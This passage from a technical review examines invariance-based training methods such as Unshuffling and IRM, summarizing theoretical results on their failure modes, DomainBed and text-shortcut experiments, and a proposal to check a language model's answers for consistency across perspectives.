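Unshuffling got its best results with the same labels that VQA-CP uses to separate training from test questions, so the labels identify exactly which correlation will change. A practitioner facing an unknown change would not have this information. In the supplement, Teney and colleagues concede that using the labels "somewhat defeats the very objective" of the benchmark. They add that other recent methods had also used the labels, and that they developed the clustered version to show the method could work without them.

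The clustered version is a good reply to the objection that the method needs the annotations, but a weaker one to the objection that it needs to know which bias the test targets. "Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization" clusters by the form of the question because models were known to rely on it too heavily. It also reports higher accuracy when the clusters agree more closely with the labeled types, and concludes that clustering approximates the labels. Knowing roughly where a bias lies is still a more realistic requirement than having a label for every example, and the paper acknowledges that the method needs such knowledge.

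The gain is also hard to explain by invariance because most question types fall in a single environment. The link between "What sport" and "tennis" is therefore either present or absent in an environment, and does not vary in strength as in IRM's examples. The stable link between a racket in the image and the answer "tennis" is largely confined to one environment too, so comparing environments gives little basis for keeping one link and discarding the other.

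The gain may instead come from weakening the model's reliance on broader cues, such as the word "What". The penalty may also make the heads less overconfident in answers that are common in only one environment, which would help on VQA-CP whether or not the features became more stable. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and the objective does not guarantee that training will favor stable features. The paper does not report a more direct test, which would spread every question type across all the environments and vary how often each answer occurs, so that "tennis" might account for 80% of the sports answers in one environment and 40% in another.

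## What proofs and later tests say about invariance training

Theorists have mostly studied IRM and its approximation IRMv1, not Unshuffling's penalty on differences between heads. Applying their results to Unshuffling takes an extra argument, which works for only some of them.

### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyzed IRM in a simple classification model. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two groups of features with normally distributed noise. The stable features have mean y·μ, with the same μ in every environment. The d spurious features have mean y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The learner sees a transformation of all these features and has unlimited data from each of E environments.

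If the transformation and the feature extractor are both linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of environments, E, is larger than the number of spurious features, d. If it is, then barring unlikely coincidences, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's condition relies on stable features alone. If E is at most d and the environments' averages μₑ are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features also satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the best stable rule. Since IRM minimizes error among the solutions that satisfy its condition, it returns one that uses spurious features.

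For example, suppose the ground and sky in a photograph are two spurious features with equal noise. For cows, their average values are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, and for camels the signs are reversed. Each feature is unstable by itself, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both environments. The same head is therefore optimal for the sum in both, and IRM's condition can't exclude it. Adding a third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would let IRM exclude the sum, because it would average 2 there.

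This failure also applies to Unshuffling. The same head is optimal for the sum in both environments, so the separate heads can agree without raising the error. The variance penalty is then zero, and adding the sum to the stable features lowers the error. The theorem's guarantee for IRM when environments outnumber spurious features does not extend to Unshuffling. The earlier regression example had two environments and only one spurious variable, X₂, yet Unshuffling's objective was still lower with X₂. The requirement is demanding even for IRM. Unshuffling worked best on VQA-CP with 15 environments, which in the linear model could rule out at most 14 spurious features, and question wording probably contains more.

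For non-linear transformations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features when their values are typical of a training environment and uses them otherwise. With many spurious features, almost all training examples are typical, so the predictor looks invariant and its IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, almost no example is typical, and the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and is nearly optimal for IRMv1, but not that training would find it.

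The paper's corollaries extend these results to a penalty by Bellot and van der Schaar and to risk extrapolation (REx), a method by Krueger and colleagues that penalizes differences in loss between environments. The corollaries do not cover Unshuffling, but its penalty on the non-linear predictor would be exactly zero because that predictor uses the same head in every environment.

### When the linear version does worse than ERM

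Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, cite Unshuffling as one of the new approaches to training in the IRM paradigm. Their main example concerns the gap between the full IRM principle, which lets the head be any function of the features, and the version that IRMv1 approximates, which allows only linear heads. In this example, a linear head only multiplies the prediction by a number.

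The example is a simplified form of Colored MNIST, a test from the IRM paper in which the color of a handwritten digit is a spurious cue to its label. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ stands for its color and has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The table gives each rule's output when X₁ is +1 (the signs reverse when it is −1) and its loss, half the mean squared error.

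| Rule | Output if X₂ agrees | Output if X₂ disagrees | Training loss (20%) | Training loss (25%) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores color, so its loss is the same in every environment. Linear IRM relies on color even more than ERM, because two errors cancel. In the 20% environment, the correct average of Y is 0.946 when the two cues agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The linear rule outputs 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling both outputs up would improve the second and worsen the first by the same amount, so the slope of the loss is zero. The same cancellation occurs in the 25% environment, where the correct averages are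 0.929 and 0.500. The rule does not satisfy full IRM, because a head that could adjust the two outputs separately would improve on it in both environments.

Adding environments does not help if color is a good cue in all of them. Linear IRM keeps the same rule for any number of training environments in which color is wrong less than 28% of the time. However, the first three rules in the table always predict the sign of X₁, so they differ only in how confident their predictions are, and all are right 90% of the time in the test.

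Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits with these error rates. The failure was milder there, with IRMv1 and ERM having about the same test loss. On the original Colored MNIST, where color is a better cue than shape in training, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM. Unshuffling would fail differently in the two-bit example. With the relative variance and a very large λ, the minimum of its objective would approach the ERM rule.

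### Conditions under which IRM has an advantage

Some theory also supports IRM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares how much data IRM and ERM need under different kinds of change between environments. Under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the expected answer to any given input does not, the two methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data.

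The result is different if a spurious feature is an effect of the answer, like X₂ in the regression example, or shares a hidden cause with it. For linear and polynomial models of this kind, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. IRM comes close to the stable rule if its penalty is kept to at most a small number ε. The distance to the stable rule then shrinks in proportion to √ε, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε². In the linear case, this guarantee requires about twice as many environments as input dimensions. For a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments grows like the p-th power of the dimension.

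Experiments on four variants of Colored MNIST agreed with the theory. Neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better under covariate shift, and IRM had lower error on the other three variants. But when a hidden cause linked color and label, IRM was only slightly better than guessing, with an error rate of 45% against 50% for guessing and 70% for ERM.

Visual question answering does not clearly fit either case. An image and a question mostly determine the answer wherever they come from, which resembles covariate shift. But the covariate-shift theorem also assumes that every environment covers all possible inputs, whereas Unshuffling's environments contain different types of question. The theory therefore neither predicts nor rules out the gain on VQA-CP.

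Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a result that does not depend on linear or polynomial models. They consider all environments in which the stable variables have the same relationship to the answer, and judge a rule by its highest loss in any of them. An exact solution to the IRM problem minimizes this worst-case loss under these conditions:

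- Features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every value of the stable variables.
- The feature vector has more dimensions than the stable variables.
- In regression, the probability density of the answer is continuous. In classification, the stable variables always leave at least two answers possible.

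The proof relies most on the first condition. That condition fails in the example of the ground and the sky, where the sum is invariant in two environments but not in a third. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would satisfy it in their general setting. The condition on classification is also restrictive, since it excludes tasks where the stable variables determine the answer, as an animal's shape usually determines its species. The proof assumes that the learner solves IRM exactly, so its guarantee does not extend to IRMv1 or Unshuffling.

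### Natural domains and deliberate shortcuts

The best-known early test of IRM was discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for methods that learn from several environments (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM but not Unshuffling, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment, such as sketches or the pictures from one wildlife camera, and trained on the rest. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

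No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three procedures they used to choose settings. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Their ERM baseline also outperformed the published results they compared it with. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

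The choice of settings mattered most on Colored MNIST, the one dataset built around a spurious correlation that changes sharply. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training environments, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen on the test environment. IRM could therefore find a better rule, but no one could tell from the training environments which settings would produce it. Unshuffling has a similar problem on VQA-CP, where ERM had the highest validation accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete.

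Six years later, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues obtained much better results for IRMv1 on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). They used a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear head on top. The three tasks were to judge whether a book review was helpful, assign a news article to a topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

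For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- They inserted a word that depended on the label.
- They inserted a word that shared a hidden cause with the label.
- They selected examples so that an existing feature of the text tended to match the label.

The shortcut was useful in both training environments, but more reliable in one. For example, an inserted word might match the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers reversed the shortcut in the test.

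IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on plot descriptions, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data that resembled the training set, IRMv1 lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected when a model stops using a useful cue. Its accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise with the difference between the environments. When the environments don't differ, IRMv1 behaves like ERM because there is no difference to detect.

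The researchers also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They made ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female profession. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, they reversed the correlation. They also made 25% of the labels wrong, which weakens the legitimate cues. Average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1, but results varied widely between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

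A shortcut was harder to remove when it had a meaning of its own. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mainly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mainly into negative ones. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name, but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews and from 73.9% to 70.4% on the test set overall. A weight of 10 raised overall accuracy to 74.5% but left the model more sensitive to the names.

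These results do not contradict DomainBed, because the two studies tested IRM on different problems. Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut, built environments in which its strength varied, and reversed it in the test. Most of DomainBed's environments are picture styles or places, and nobody arranged them to expose a particular shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many of these datasets resemble covariate shift, since people labeled the images and would label them similarly in any environment. Their theory predicts no clear winner under covariate shift. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when they were designed to differ in how common a known bias was.

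The models also differ. DomainBed trained whole networks, while the text experiments trained one linear layer on fixed features, with a single shortcut and two environments. The text setup is close to the linear case in which IRM has guarantees. A whole network can also satisfy the penalty by fitting every training example almost perfectly. Almost no error then remains in any environment, so IRMv1's slopes are near zero whatever features the network uses. A linear layer can't easily do this, especially when some labels are wrong. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models and naturally occurring environments to future work.

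Unshuffling partly resembles each of the two studies. Its best split on VQA-CP used labels for the known shortcut, as in the text experiments, but it trained a feature extractor as well as the heads. The text results therefore support building environments around a known bias more than they support Unshuffling's penalty.

### Who supplies the environments

Teney and colleagues say that an attempt by Creager and colleagues to discover environments for IRM automatically failed even on toy data. They see this as support for their claim that the improvement really comes from the researcher's knowledge. Their own results with random environments support the claim more directly.

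One failed attempt does not rule out automatic discovery, because an algorithm can rely on an assumption in place of the researcher's knowledge. Learning from Failure, a related method that does not use environments, assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than the real task, and trains a deliberately biased model to find examples that contradict those features. This works only if the assumption is true, so the method would miss a shortcut that is harder to learn than the task. IRM could still detect that shortcut from a suitable pair of environments.

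In 2024 Pezeshki and colleagues, including Lopez-Paz, published XRM, an algorithm that discovers environments from data. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz writes that people usually choose the environments and so build in their own beliefs about what should stay constant, and mentions XRM as an exception. Lopez-Paz also describes the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle to out-of-distribution generalization.

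### Looking for invariance in a language model's answers

In *Against All Likelihood*, dated November 9, 2026, Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, writes that there was limited evidence that IRM was better than ERM, citing the papers by Rosenfeld and Kamath and the DomainBed study. Lopez-Paz gives two reasons. One is that a label carries only a few bits of information, so many different mechanisms can produce the same labels, and the other is that the IRM problem is non-convex and hard to compute.

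The essay still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than probability. If a language model's training data repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would learn to say so. A person who checked newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers would find that the claim did not hold across sources. Lopez-Paz suggests applying this kind of check when a language model answers a question:

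1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives.
3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers.
4. Optionally, train the model further on the result.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Self-consistency, an established technique, takes a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question but does not change the context.

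This is more promising than IRM because a language model can write out its reasoning. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" does not show whether it relied on the bird or on the water behind it. A written explanation might, but such explanations don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it has the same difficulty with environments as Unshuffling. All the perspectives come from one model, so they are not independent sources. An error found throughout the training corpus would appear in every answer and look invariant. Lopez-Paz acknowledges this limit and suggests that finding such errors would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments in the world.
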